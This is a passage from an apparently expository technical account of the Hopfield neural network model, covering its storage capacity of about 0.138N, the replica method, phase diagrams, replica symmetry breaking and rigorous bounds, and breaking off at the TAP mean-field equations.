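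Memory can persist at that point. Sompolinsky writes that if the random asymmetry is below a critical strength, the motion breaks up into separate chaotic paths, each confined to a small region around one memory. Averaging the activity over time could then recover the pattern approximately. Some learning rules other than Hebb's produce asymmetry that is correlated with the patterns, which can leave the memories perfectly stable. The 1985 Hamiltonians do not cover these cases because they require symmetric couplings for both Hopfield's and Little's updates.

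The couplings also stay fixed. Little set learning aside, arguing that it takes at least several seconds, so the connections barely change from one time step to the next. In Hopfield's model, the Hebb rule sets the couplings before recall begins. The "long-time behavior" in the 1985 paper therefore refers to how neurons settle in a network that has already learned its patterns.

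## The Hopfield model under heavy load, 1985 to 1987

The solution for a fixed number of patterns gives no storage limit, because the load p/N shrinks to zero as the network grows. In 1985 there were two conflicting estimates of the limit. Hopfield had put it at 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per neuron, based on simulations and a rough noise calculation. Weisbuch and Posner had each shown that the patterns are stable only if p is below N/(2 ln N), a fraction of N that shrinks to zero as N grows. *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) resolved the conflict by solving the model with p growing in proportion to N.

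### Perfect recall and nearly perfect recall

Hopfield had stored random patterns in networks of 30 and 100 neurons, started each network at one of its stored patterns, and let it run until it stopped changing. With 100 neurons and five patterns, the network almost always stayed at its starting pattern. With 15 patterns, about half of the runs ended with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest ended far from the pattern. Hopfield's capacity figure of 0.15N patterns for N neurons comes from this result, and it allows a few wrong neurons in a recalled pattern.

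In *Scaling laws for the attractors of Hopfield networks*, Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié (1985) required every neuron to be stable in every stored pattern. They found that under this condition the number of patterns a network of N neurons can store grows only as N/ln N. Their derivation treats the errors of different neurons as independent. They checked it by simulating networks of 50 to 500 neurons, the largest of which took more than four hours on a VAX. Two years later, *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) used techniques from coding theory to obtain rigorous limits. The network can hold N/(2 ln N) random patterns if most of them must be exactly recoverable, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be.

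The logarithm arises because a larger network has more neurons that could be wrong, so each must be less likely to be wrong. At load α, the probability that a given neuron is wrong is roughly $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$, as the next part explains. A pattern has N neurons, so the expected number of errors is about $N e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$, which is below one only if α is less than 1/(2 ln N). Requiring all the patterns to be perfect raises the number of neuron states that must be correct from N to about N², which doubles the logarithm.

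| Neurons | N/(4 ln N), every pattern perfect | N/(2 ln N), most patterns perfect | 0.138N, a few errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 72 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 271 | 543 | 1,380 |
| 1,000,000 | 18,096 | 36,191 | 138,000 |

The last column uses the limit that Amit and colleagues found. At the sizes Hopfield could simulate, a logarithmic law is hard to tell from a linear one, and the formulas hold only approximately for so few neurons.

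A memory must also correct errors in the cue. If d of the N neurons start out wrong, the input pushing each neuron toward the stored pattern is multiplied by 1 - 2d/N. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié used this to estimate how many patterns a network can store if it must correct the cue in a single round of updates. With 10% of the neurons wrong, the factor is 0.8, and the number of patterns falls to about 0.8², or 64%, of its value for a perfect cue. The true number is higher because a network can also correct a cue over several rounds.

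### Interference between patterns

Suppose the network's state is exactly pattern 1. Multiplying the field on neuron i by the value the neuron should have gives

$$\xi_i^1 h_i \approx 1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu \geq 2}\,\sum_{j\neq i} \xi_i^1 \xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}\xi_j^1$$

The 1 is the signal from pattern 1, and the double sum is interference from all the other patterns. The sum contains about pN random signs, so after division by N it has a mean of zero and a variance of p/N, which is the load α. For large N the interference is approximately Gaussian. The neuron is unstable if the interference is below -1, which is $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ standard deviations below the mean.

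This happens for 0.08% of neurons at a load of 0.10, 1.3% at 0.20 and 8% at 0.50. The errors increase smoothly, with no sign of a storage limit. According to this estimate, a network with half as many patterns as neurons would still keep 92% of each pattern.

The estimate is too optimistic because it covers only the first round of updates. The neurons that flip in that round are those the other patterns pushed hardest, so the new state resembles those patterns (or their reverses) slightly more than before. The patterns then push harder on all the other neurons, and more of those flip. Dehghani describes this as the network feeding its errors back into the noise.

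To measure the feedback, one can write the interference in terms of the overlaps $m_\mu$ between the state and the other patterns. Its variance is the sum of their squares, which Amit and colleagues wrote as αr, with

$$r = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{\mu\geq 2} m_\mu^2$$

If the state is exactly pattern 1, each squared overlap averages 1/N, so r = 1 and the variance is α, as before. Now suppose that one of the other patterns would have a small overlap $m_\mu^0$ without feedback. Its push on the neurons adds a further overlap $C m_\mu$, where C is the average response of a neuron to a small change in its field. Then

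$$m_\mu = m_\mu^0 + C\,m_\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_\mu = \frac{m_\mu^0}{1-C}$$

The interference is 11% stronger than the simple estimate if C is 0.1, and twice as strong if C is 0.5. But C also depends on the interference, because stronger interference leaves more neurons close to flipping, so a theory of the loaded network has to solve for both at once.

### From many copies to one neuron

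Amit and colleagues did this with the replica method. As in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model, the first step is to average $Z^n$ for n copies of the network, which here share the same random patterns. Apart from a constant, the weight of a set of n configurations is

$$\exp\left\{\frac{N}{2T}\sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}\left(m_\mu^a\right)^2\right\}$$

where $m_\mu^a$ is the overlap of copy a with pattern μ. Amit and colleagues singled out the pattern that the network is recalling, whose overlap m stays finite as N grows. The other overlaps are only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size, but there are αN of them, so their squares add up to an amount that one cannot neglect.

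The next step is to average over these other patterns. For one random pattern, the n numbers $\sqrt{N}\,m_\mu^a$ are sums of many random signs, so for large N they are jointly Gaussian. The correlation between the numbers for copies a and b is the overlap $Q_{ab}$ between the two copies, because copies that resemble each other also have similar overlaps with any third configuration. The average over one pattern is then a standard Gaussian integral,

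$$\left[\det\left(I - \frac{Q}{T}\right)\right]^{-1/2}$$

where Q is the n × n table of overlaps between copies, with 1 on the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. The other patterns contribute the same factor, so the full average is this factor to the power αN. The patterns themselves have disappeared. They leave behind an attraction between the copies that grows with the load.

The remaining expression depends on the neurons only through m and the table Q, so the neurons can be treated one at a time. A pull of strength m draws the n copies of each neuron towards the recalled pattern, and the copies also attract one another. Like Sherrington and Kirkpatrick before them, Amit and colleagues assumed that every pair of copies has the same overlap q. The attraction between the copies of one neuron is then equivalent to a random field that acts on all of them alike, because $e^{x^2/2}$ equals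 the average of $e^{xz}$ over a Gaussian variable z with mean 0 and variance 1.

Letting n go to zero leaves a single neuron in a field $m + \sqrt{\alpha r}\,z$. The values of m, q and r that make the free energy stationary satisfy three equations:

$$m = \left\langle \tanh\left(\frac{m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z}{T}\right)\right\rangle_z$$

$$q = \left\langle \tanh^2\left(\frac{m+\sqrt{\alpha r}\,z}{T}\right)\right\rangle_z$$

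$$r = \frac{q}{(1-C)^2}, \qquad C = \frac{1-q}{T}$$

Here m is the overlap with the recalled pattern, q measures how firmly the neurons are frozen, whatever the pattern, and r is the strength of the interference after feedback. The equation for r contains the same factor of 1/(1 - C) as the argument about overlaps above. The average over z is over the neurons of one network, since each neuron receives a different amount of interference.

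These equations reduce to those of the earlier models in two limits. At zero load the random field vanishes, and the first equation becomes m = tanh(m/T), the result for a fixed number of patterns. At very heavy load the overlap is zero, and the second equation becomes the SK model's, with T replaced by $T/\sqrt{\alpha}$. So many patterns contribute to each coupling that the couplings behave as if they were drawn at random.

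### Solving the equations without noise

At zero temperature, each neuron takes the sign of its field and q goes to 1. The response C stays finite because some neurons have a field so close to zero that a tiny push can flip them. The equations become

$$m = \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right), \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\; e^{-m^2/(2\alpha r)}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{(1-C)^2}$$

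where erf is the error function, which here gives the fraction of neurons that are right minus the fraction that are wrong.

One can solve the equations by repeated substitution. For α = 0.10, the starting point is a perfect memory without feedback, m = 1 and r = 1. The first equation gives m = erf(2.236) = 0.9984, which means that 0.078% of the neurons are wrong, the same as in the simple estimate. The second gives C = 2.523 × $e^{-5}$ = 0.017, and the third gives r = 1/0.983² = 1.035, so the variance of the interference is 3.5% larger than at the start. Substituting the new m and r gives 0.096% wrong neurons and r = 1.041, and after a few more rounds the numbers stop changing.

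The same procedure at α = 0.15 gives a very different result:

| Round | Wrong neurons, α = 0.10 | r, α = 0.10 | Wrong neurons, α = 0.15 | r, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.078% | 1.035 | 0.5% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.096% | 1.041 | 0.9% | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.100% | 1.043 | 1.6% | 1.47 |
| 8 | 0.100% | 1.043 | 3.7% | 2.10 |
| 11 | 0.100% | 1.043 | 10.6% | 4.55 |
| Final value | 0.100% | 1.043 | 50% | 9.4 |

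The rounds are steps in the arithmetic, not updates of a real network. At a load of 0.10, feedback raises the number of errors by about a quarter and then dies out. At 0.15, each increase in errors causes another until half of the neurons are wrong, so the overlap with the pattern is zero.

The exact limit lies between these loads. Writing $x = m/\sqrt{2\alpha r}$ reduces the three equations to one:

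$$\sqrt{2\alpha} = \frac{1}{x}\left[\operatorname{erf}(x) - \frac{2x}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-x^2}\right]$$

As x increases from zero, the right-hand side rises from 0 to a maximum of about 0.525 near x = 1.51 and then falls. The equation has no solution if $\sqrt{2\alpha}$ is above this maximum, so the largest possible load is 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Below that load the equation has two solutions, and only the one with the larger overlap is stable. At α = 0.10 the stable solution has an overlap of 0.998 and the unstable one has an overlap of about 0.86.

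### The sudden loss of every memory

At a load of 0.138, the overlap is still 0.967. Amit and colleagues give the share of wrong neurons as 1.5%, although this overlap corresponds to slightly more than 1.6%. The simple estimate gives less than 0.4% at this load, so feedback multiplies the errors by more than four. Adding a few more patterns eliminates the retrieval state, and the overlap drops to zero. In a network with few patterns, by contrast, noise shrinks the overlap gradually to zero as the temperature approaches 1.

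All the patterns disappear together, including those the network stored first, because the Hebb rule gives them equal weight. Hopfield had already noticed that overloading makes every memory irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget. As one remedy, he restricted each coupling to whole numbers from -3 to 3 and ignored any change that would take it outside this range. The network then retained only recent patterns, with slightly more noise.

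The formula for the errors at light load explains how both 1985 estimates could be correct. For small α, the number of wrong neurons is

$$N\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}}\; e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$$

At α = 0.05, about four neurons in a million are wrong. A network of a billion neurons would then have about 4,000 errors in each memory, which is not perfect recall, but 99.9996% of its neurons would be right. The *fraction* of errors goes to zero as the load decreases, whatever the size of the network, but the *number* of errors goes to zero only if the load is below 1/(2 ln N), which agrees with Weisbuch and Posner.

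Amit and colleagues also noted that their limit agrees with Hopfield's estimate, but the two values come from different versions of the model. Hopfield's simulated neurons had the values 0 and 1 with a threshold of zero, which doubles the variance of the interference relative to the square of the signal. Hopfield pointed out that using -1 and +1 doubles the storage at a given accuracy, and Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié confirmed this in simulations. By this reckoning, Hopfield's 15 patterns in 100 neurons interfered as much as 30 would in the network that Amit and colleagues solved. The two values may agree near 0.15 partly because Hopfield's networks were small, and the transition is not sharp in small networks.

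The three physicists gave a fuller account, with simulations, in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987). The equations predict that above the limit a network loses all resemblance to the stored pattern. The simulated networks kept some resemblance, but made too many errors for meaningful retrieval. The 1985 paper suggests an explanation. A network without noise can stop at any configuration that no single flip improves, and even above the limit some of these may partly resemble a pattern. The equations describe only states with energy barriers that grow in proportion to N, and a little noise destroys the other stopping points much faster.

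### The lowest state is often not a memory

The equations also have a solution with m = 0 at every load. It describes a spin-glass state, in which the neurons are frozen but match none of the patterns. The energies of the two kinds of state follow from the Hamiltonian, which rewards every squared overlap. Per neuron and at zero temperature, the energy is

$$E = -\frac{m^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha(r-1)}{2}$$

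Nearly all of the retrieval state's energy comes from the first term. A perfect copy of the pattern has an energy of -0.5, while the retrieval state at a load of 0.138 has a slightly lower energy of -0.5014. Its energy is lower because a few neurons differ from the stored pattern and so fit the other patterns better.

In the spin-glass state, the energy comes entirely from small overlaps with a very large number of patterns. For this state,

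$$E = -\frac{1}{\pi} - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\pi}}$$

At α = 0.10 this gives -0.571, below the retrieval state's -0.500. The two energies are equal at a load of about 0.05, and Amit and colleagues put the crossing at 0.051. Below this load, the memories are the network's lowest-energy states. Between 0.051 and 0.138 they are still stable, but the spin-glass state has lower energy.

As the load goes to zero, the spin-glass energy approaches -1/π, or about -0.318. In a network with a fixed number of patterns, a mixture of a very large number of patterns has the same energy. Amit and colleagues took this as a sign that the many mixtures merge to form the spin-glass state. Load removes mixtures of only a few patterns, much as noise does. The equal mixture of three patterns is stable only at loads below 0.03 patterns per neuron, and at a load of 0.02 only below T = 0.14. Mixtures of more patterns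 disappear at even lower loads and temperatures. A network with a load of 0.05 therefore has almost perfect memories and no three-pattern mixtures to get trapped in.

A network can recall a memory that is not its lowest-energy state because it starts from a cue near that memory and stays close to it. In a network of 1,000 neurons with a load of 0.10, the spin-glass state is about 70 units of energy lower than the memory, but an energy barrier keeps the network from reaching it. Both the energy difference and the barrier grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Diamond similarly persists at room pressure, although graphite has the lower free energy.

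Making the memories the lowest states would not help recall much either, since they all have the same energy and only the cue determines which one is the right answer. Recall therefore depends on whether the retrieval state exists and how close the cue must be to it. The relevant limit for the state's existence is 0.138 rather than 0.051.

The spin-glass state makes recall harder because it is stable against small overlaps with the patterns. In a lightly loaded network just below T = 1, any slight resemblance to a pattern grows until the network recalls that pattern. Under heavy load, if the cue overlaps too little with the pattern, the network settles into the spin-glass state instead.

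### The phase diagram

With noise included, a large network's behaviour depends on the load and the temperature. Three temperatures mark the boundaries between kinds of behaviour, and all three change with the load.

The neurons first freeze at the spin-glass temperature $T_g$. To find it, set m = 0 and suppose that q is very small. Since tanh²(u) is close to u² for small u, the equation for q becomes $q = \alpha r/T^2$, while the equation for r becomes $r = q/(1-1/T)^2$. Together they give

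$$q = \frac{\alpha\, q}{(T-1)^2}$$

A small nonzero q is possible only if $(T-1)^2 = \alpha$, so the transition occurs at

$$T_g = 1+\sqrt{\alpha}$$

Storing more patterns therefore makes the neurons freeze at a higher temperature, but also makes it harder for them to freeze in the right arrangement. The spin-glass temperature is 1.2 at a load of 0.04 and 1.5 at a load of 0.25. The neurons freeze gradually, with q rising smoothly from zero as the network cools.

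Retrieval states appear at a lower temperature, $T_M$, where the overlap jumps from zero to a nonzero value. $T_M$ is 1 at zero load and falls to zero at the capacity limit. At a third temperature, $T_c$, the retrieval states become the lowest in free energy. $T_c$ is also 1 at zero load, but it reaches zero at a load of only 0.051. Cooling through $T_c$ releases latent heat, as when water freezes, because the state with the lowest free energy changes abruptly from one kind to another.

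| Phase | Temperatures | Possible loads | m | q | Behaviour of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramagnetic | Above $T_g$ | All | 0 | 0 | Neurons keep flipping and no arrangement lasts |
| Spin-glass | Between $T_M$ and $T_g$, or anywhere below $T_g$ if the load exceeds 0.138 | All above zero | 0 | Above 0 | Neurons freeze in an arrangement that matches no pattern |
| Metastable retrieval | Between $T_c$ and $T_M$, or anywhere below $T_M$ if the load exceeds 0.051 | Below 0.138 | Above 0 near a pattern | Above 0 | A good cue leads to its pattern, but the spin-glass state has lower free energy |
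| Stable retrieval | Below $T_c$ | Below 0.051 | Above 0 near a pattern | Above 0 | A good cue leads to its pattern, and the patterns have the lowest free energy |

Erazo, Acevedo and Ingrosso (2026), in *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model*, compared this diagram with simulations of 1,024 neurons. They started some runs from a random state and others from a state with an overlap of 0.9 with one pattern, and distinguished the phases using a measure of how many neurons vary independently. Runs that began near a pattern stayed there up to about $T_M$, while runs from random states reached a pattern only below about $T_c$. Between the two temperatures, the starting state decided the outcome, as one would expect if the memories are metastable there.

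In their runs at a load of 0.04, which is 41 patterns, the network passed through several phases. At T = 1.3, it had almost no overlap with any pattern. At T = 0.7, it settled in a state that partly overlapped several patterns, and at T = 0.4, it recalled a single pattern almost perfectly.

They kept the network small because finding a pattern from a random start takes prohibitively long in larger ones. But a small network hides part of the spin-glass phase. At T = 1.0, the theory for an infinite network gives q ≈ 0.17, but the simulated value was close to zero. The neurons had frozen, but the whole network kept jumping between a state and its reverse, which an infinite network would never do. As a result, each neuron averaged to zero over a long run.

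### Negative entropies

The calculation rests on the assumption that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, and Amit and colleagues knew that this assumption fails at low temperature. At zero temperature their entropy per neuron is

$$S = -\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\ln(1-C) + \frac{C}{1-C}\right]$$

This is negative whenever C is between 0 and 1, the same impossible result that had exposed the error in the original solution of the SK model. The size of the violation differs greatly between the states:

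| State at zero temperature | Entropy per spin |
|---|---|
| Retrieval state at a load of 0.10 | -0.00001 |
| Retrieval state at the capacity limit | -0.0014 |
| Spin-glass state at the capacity limit | -0.07 |
| SK model | -0.16 |

The first value follows from the formula with C = 0.021, and Amit and colleagues report the other three. At very heavy load, the formula gives -1/(2π) for the spin-glass state, the same value as for the SK model.

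They also tested directly whether small differences between the copies would grow, as de Almeida and Thouless had done for the SK model. In the spin-glass state the differences grow at every temperature below $T_g$, so the solution for that state is wrong throughout the phase. In the retrieval states they grow only below a much lower temperature, which for light loads is approximately

$$T_R \approx \sqrt{\frac{8\alpha}{9\pi}}\; e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$$

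At a load of 0.10, the assumption that all the replicas (the copies of the network used in the calculation) are equivalent fails only below a temperature of about 0.001. At that temperature nearly every neuron is already frozen in its correct state, so a more accurate treatment of the replicas would change little. Amit and colleagues therefore expected the error rates and energies of the memories to barely change, and the simulations in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* supported this.

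However, if the copies form nested groups, as in Parisi's solution, each memory at zero temperature is a cluster of many states. These states have the same overlap with the pattern but differ in which neurons are wrong. Amit and colleagues thought the barriers between them were probably no higher than about $\sqrt{N}$, while those between different memories are proportional to $N$. They also expected the correct solution to raise the free energy of the spin-glass state, so the memories could remain the lowest states somewhat beyond a load of 0.051. They wrote that the capacity might also be slightly higher than 0.138.

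## Testing the replica answer, from 1986

Amit and colleagues expected replica symmetry breaking to change the storage capacity only slightly. Confirming this took until 1994, partly because a 1986 calculation had given a wrong value that agreed well with simulations.

### When the copies stop being equivalent

Whether all pairs of copies can share one overlap depends on how single neurons respond to a small push. A neuron with field h changes its average value by

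$$\chi = \frac{1}{T}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{h}{T}\right)$$

per unit of extra field. This response is large if the field is weaker than about T and almost zero if it is much stronger. Amit and colleagues found that the equal-overlap solution is stable only if

$$\alpha\,\langle \chi^2\rangle < (1-C)^2$$

where the brackets denote an average over the neurons and C is the average of χ, the same C that measures feedback in the equations for m, q and r. Too many neurons with a field near zero make the solution unstable.

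In the spin-glass state m is zero, and substituting the equations for q and r turns the condition into

$$v\,\langle \operatorname{sech}^4 u\rangle < \langle \tanh^2 u\rangle$$

where u is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $v = \alpha r/T^2$. The load now enters only through v, and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model leads to the same inequality. Both sides are zero at the spin-glass temperature, where v = 0. As the network cools and v grows, the left side pulls ahead, by about $4v^3/3$ at first. At v = 1 it is 0.46 and the right side is 0.39. The inequality therefore fails as soon as the neurons begin to freeze, which is why the solution is wrong throughout the spin-glass phase.

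The condition holds down to much lower temperatures for the memories. In a retrieval state most neurons have a field of about 1 in the right direction, and at low temperature only the few whose field lies within about T of zero respond. The fraction of such neurons is proportional to T and each contributes about $1/T^2$ to the average of χ², so this average grows like 1/T on cooling. But at light load the average is multiplied by a tiny factor, $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$, which comes from the density of fields near zero. Even near the capacity limit, where more neurons have fields close to zero, the condition fails only below a temperature of about 0.024.

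### The capacity from 0.1379 to 0.1382

Simulations in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* had put the capacity at 0.145 ± 0.009. The equal-overlap value, 0.1379, lies within that uncertainty, but physicists suspected that replica symmetry breaking explained the difference. In 1986 Crisanti, Amit and Gutfreund divided the copies into groups, the first step of Parisi's scheme, and obtained 0.144, which seemed to settle the matter.

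Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, repeated the calculation as part of a study of more general networks and could not reproduce this number. They started from the same expression for the free energy. Crisanti and colleagues had searched for its stationary point with a random numerical method, whereas Steffan and Kühn derived the equations for that point and solved them:

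| Calculation | Capacity without noise | Entropy per neuron at that load |
|---|---|---|
| All copies equivalent | 0.1379056 | -0.001445 |
| One level of groups | 0.1381865 | -0.000104 |
| Two levels of groups | 0.1381877 | -0.000097 |

Later papers usually quote the last two capacities as 0.138186 and 0.138187. In a network of a million neurons, the first level of grouping adds 281 patterns to the original 137,906, and the second adds one more.

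Because the change was so small, the new calculation, rather than the old one, might have missed something. To check, Steffan and Kühn treated the group size as a free parameter and found that no value raised the capacity above 0.1382. They also recovered their one-level equations as a special case of the two-level ones, and a colleague, Huyghebaert, confirmed the one-level result to nine digits with separate software.

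A second defect of the equal-overlap solution hints at how far further levels could raise the capacity. Naef and Canning noticed in 1992 that its capacity peaks at 0.1381885 slightly above zero temperature, at T = 0.024. A network with a load of 0.1381 would then lose its memories when cooled, which is hard to believe. The SK model has a similar anomaly, which is thought to disappear in Parisi's full solution. By analogy, Steffan and Kühn conjectured that the true capacity stays almost constant below T = 0.024, which would put it at about 0.13819. Both of their corrected values lie just under that figure. The entropy is still slightly negative at two levels, and they expected it to reach zero only with infinitely many.

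Others have since reached the same results without copies. *Replica symmetry breaking in neural networks* (2020) recovers the one-level and two-level free energies, though it assumes Parisi's pattern of overlaps from the start. In *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, Stojnic (2024) used a technique for comparing random processes and obtained capacities of 0.137906 and, at the next level of approximation, 0.138186. I don't think this agreement proves the capacity, but it makes another mistake like the one in 1986 unlikely.

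### What simulations can resolve

If the correction is only 0.2%, it cannot explain a simulated value of 0.145. According to Steffan and Kühn, Müller ran new simulations after hearing of their result, and a conventional extrapolation to infinite network size supported the lower capacity.

A larger discrepancy remained for patterns in which only 10% of the neurons are active. With the best firing threshold, the theory gives a capacity of 0.484 for equivalent copies and 0.495 with one level of groups, but simulations gave 0.585. Steffan and Kühn suggested two possible reasons. A noiseless network might stop in valleys whose barriers grow more slowly than N, which would make the extrapolation unreliable, or it might freeze in states that an equilibrium calculation does not detect.

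Finite networks blur the transition even when the theory is right, because some patterns happen to resemble the other stored patterns more than others do. The interference with a given pattern depends on the sum of its squared overlaps with the rest, and for p patterns this sum varies by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/p}$. With 1,000 neurons and 138 patterns the variation is 12%, so at a nominal load of 0.138 some patterns have the interference typical of a load of 0.12 and others that of 0.155. Only some of the patterns can then be recalled, so the average overlap declines gradually instead of jumping to zero. With a million neurons the variation is still 0.4%, twice the correction from replica symmetry breaking, so detecting that correction requires averaging over many patterns.

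Erazo and colleagues saw this kind of rounding in their network of 1,024 neurons. As they raised the temperature, the overlap with the recalled pattern fell smoothly to zero, and the transitions occurred at slightly different temperatures than in an infinite network.

The measured capacity also depends on how success is defined. For a replication in the 2026 chapter, Dehghani flipped 10% of the neurons in each cue and then updated all the neurons together. He measured the average final overlap and whether the overlap exceeded 0.9, and the two criteria placed the transition at different loads. A corrupted cue is also a harder test than a perfect one, because the network must reach the retrieval state from an overlap of 0.8. This is easy at light load. In a separate run with 400 neurons and 18 patterns, a load of 0.045, the network recovered a pattern perfectly from a cue with 28% of its neurons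 flipped.

Simulations can nevertheless match theory well at moderate sizes. In *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026), the network stores several noisy copies of each pattern and must recover the original, which it never received. With about 1,000 neurons, the simulated capacity agreed closely with the calculated one at every noise level.

### Lower bounds on the capacity

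In 1988 Charles Newman proved that the network works as a memory at loads up to 0.056. He showed that all configurations differing from a pattern in a suitably chosen fraction of the neurons have higher energy than the pattern, by an amount proportional to N. A noiseless network that starts at the pattern cannot cross this barrier, because its energy cannot rise. Loukianova improved the bound to 0.071 and Talagrand to 0.08.

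The number of configurations on the barrier grows exponentially with N, and a proof has to control all of them at once. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, reached 0.113 in 2000 by using a weaker requirement. They considered the lowest-energy configuration at a given distance from the pattern and showed that correcting one of its wrong neurons lowers the energy further. There must then be a minimum closer to the pattern, even if the barrier is no higher than the pattern itself. The weaker requirement matters because Stojnic's calculation gives a capacity of only about 0.130 under Newman's definition, so sharper versions of Newman's argument could never have reached 0.138.

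Upper bounds are harder still to prove. Bovier's *Comment on "Capacity of the Hopfield model"* identified an error in a 1997 paper in which Feng and Tirozzi claimed to have found the exact capacity. They had treated the interference on all N neurons as independent Gaussian noise. The central limit theorem justifies this for any fixed number of neurons, but the stability of a whole pattern depends on the largest of N values, which the theorem does not cover. Bovier's counterexample is a list of N Gaussian numbers with the last one replaced by N. Any fixed number of entries looks Gaussian in the limit, yet the maximum is always N. Loukianova proved that at any load above zero the lowest-energy state lies a finite distance from every pattern, but this does not limit how many patterns the network can recall.

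### The free energy becomes a theorem

A separate line of work concerns the equilibrium formulas. In *Rigorous Results on the Hopfield Model of Neural Networks*, Bovier and Gayrard describe a theorem by Pastur, Shcherbina and Tirozzi, which shows that the equal-overlap equations of Amit and colleagues are exact if the order parameter q does not vary from one large sample to another. *The infinite volume limit of the Hopfield neural networks in the replica-symmetric regime* (2024) specifies which fluctuations must vanish, though proving that they do is the hard part.

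Talagrand proved this for temperatures above $1+\sqrt{\alpha}$, which covers the whole paramagnetic phase. Below T = 1, his theorem covers sufficiently small loads, provided an external field favours one of the patterns. Bovier and Gayrard report that they and Picco had also constructed a separate equilibrium state for each pattern at small loads. Outside these ranges, mathematicians could not even show that the free energy per neuron converges as N grows.

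Ali, Boursier and colleagues (2026), in *Free energy of the Hopfield model*, closed that gap for every temperature and load. (Ali obtained the first proof that the limit exists with help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.) Let F be the limit of $\ln Z$ per neuron, apart from a constant. With m for the overlap with one pattern, their result is equivalent to

$$F(\alpha,T) = \max_{0\le m\le 1}\left\{F_{\rm G}(\alpha,T,m) - \frac{m^2}{2T}\right\}$$

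where $F_{\rm G}$ is the same quantity for a network whose patterns consist of Gaussian numbers instead of ±1, placed in a uniform field of strength m. Calculating $F_{\rm G}$ involves an optimisation over all possible distributions of the overlap between two copies, as in Parisi's theory. The equal-overlap solution is the case in which the best distribution has a single value.

A recalled pattern affects the free energy differently if its entries are ±1 than if they are Gaussian, and the proof has to account for this. Only a bounded number of patterns can have a large overlap with the network's state, so Ali and colleagues kept those as ±1 patterns and replaced all the others with Gaussian ones. They then showed that keeping one ±1 pattern is enough.

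At T = 1 and above, the best value of m is zero at every load. At loads below $(\pi-2)^2/(8\pi)$, or about 0.052, the best value is positive at low enough temperatures. This threshold is very close to the load of 0.051 at which Amit and colleagues found that the memories become the lowest states. Ali and colleagues do not think their bound is the best possible, which fits the earlier expectation that replica symmetry breaking moves this crossing to a slightly higher load.

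They still only expect the equal-overlap solution to hold in the retrieval phase down to the very low temperature where the stability test fails. The theorem also does not determine the capacity, because metastable memories do not affect the limiting free energy. The best rigorous lower bound on the capacity in Stojnic's survey of earlier work is 0.113, and neither of Stojnic's surveys lists an upper bound near 0.138.

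### Storing more than 0.138N patterns

The figure of 0.138 applies to random, independent patterns, half of whose entries are +1, stored by the Hebb rule in couplings between pairs of neurons. Dehghani notes that other learning rules can store close to N patterns by suitable criteria, and the best possible weights can store more. Changing the energy function can also raise the capacity. The dense associative memories that Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016 replace the square of each overlap with a steeper function, such as its nth power. A pattern that matches the network's state then outweighs the many that match it slightly, and the capacity grows as $N^{n-1}$ instead of N. If every neuron must be right, the approximate formulas for 100 neurons give 11 patterns for n = 2, 362 for n = 3 and 7,238 for n = 4. With an exponential function, the number of patterns can grow exponentially with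 N. However, Sugawara and Hukushima (2026) point out in *Statistical mechanics of a three-body Hopfield model with finite connectivity* that in the power-law versions the number of couplings grows as $N^n$, and additional metastable states can shrink the region from which the network recovers each memory.

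## The spin-glass transition in a single network, 1997

The replica method first averages over all possible sets of patterns, so it describes a typical network but not the individual neurons of any particular one. In *Mean-field theory for a spin-glass model of neural networks* (1997), Nakanishi and Takayama instead fixed one set of patterns, found equations for the average state of each neuron, and averaged over patterns only at the end.

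Thouless, Anderson and Palmer (TAP) had done the same for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model in 1977, and other physicists had used their equations to map the model's valleys and count its local minima. Nakanishi and Takayama wanted equations that would similarly complement the replica theory of the Hopfield model. A 1987 textbook by Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro already contained TAP equations for the Hopfield model, but Nakanishi and Takayama thought part of the derivation still needed justification.

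### The echo of a spin

Let $M_i$ be the thermal average of spin i. The simplest approximation, naive mean-field theory, replaces the fluctuating field on each spin by its average:

$$M_i = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j J_{ij} M_j\right)$$

This sum overcounts because it includes spin i's effect on itself. Spin i shifts its neighbours' averages a little, and these shifts act back on it through the same couplings. This feedback reverses whenever the spin does, so it favours neither value. *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (2024) explains that only the other spins should determine the effective field, so one has to subtract the spin's own contribution.

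In the SK model the echo is easy to calculate. Spin i changes the field on neighbour j by $J_{ij}M_i$, and the neighbour's average changes by $(1-M_j^2)/T$ times that amount. The change returns to spin i through another factor of $J_{ij}$. Each squared coupling is about 1/N and there are N neighbours, so the echoes add up to $CM_i$, where $C = (1-q)/T$ is again the average response of a spin to a small push. The TAP equations for the SK model are

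$$M_i = \tanh\left[\frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_j J_{ij} M_j - C M_i\right)\right]$$

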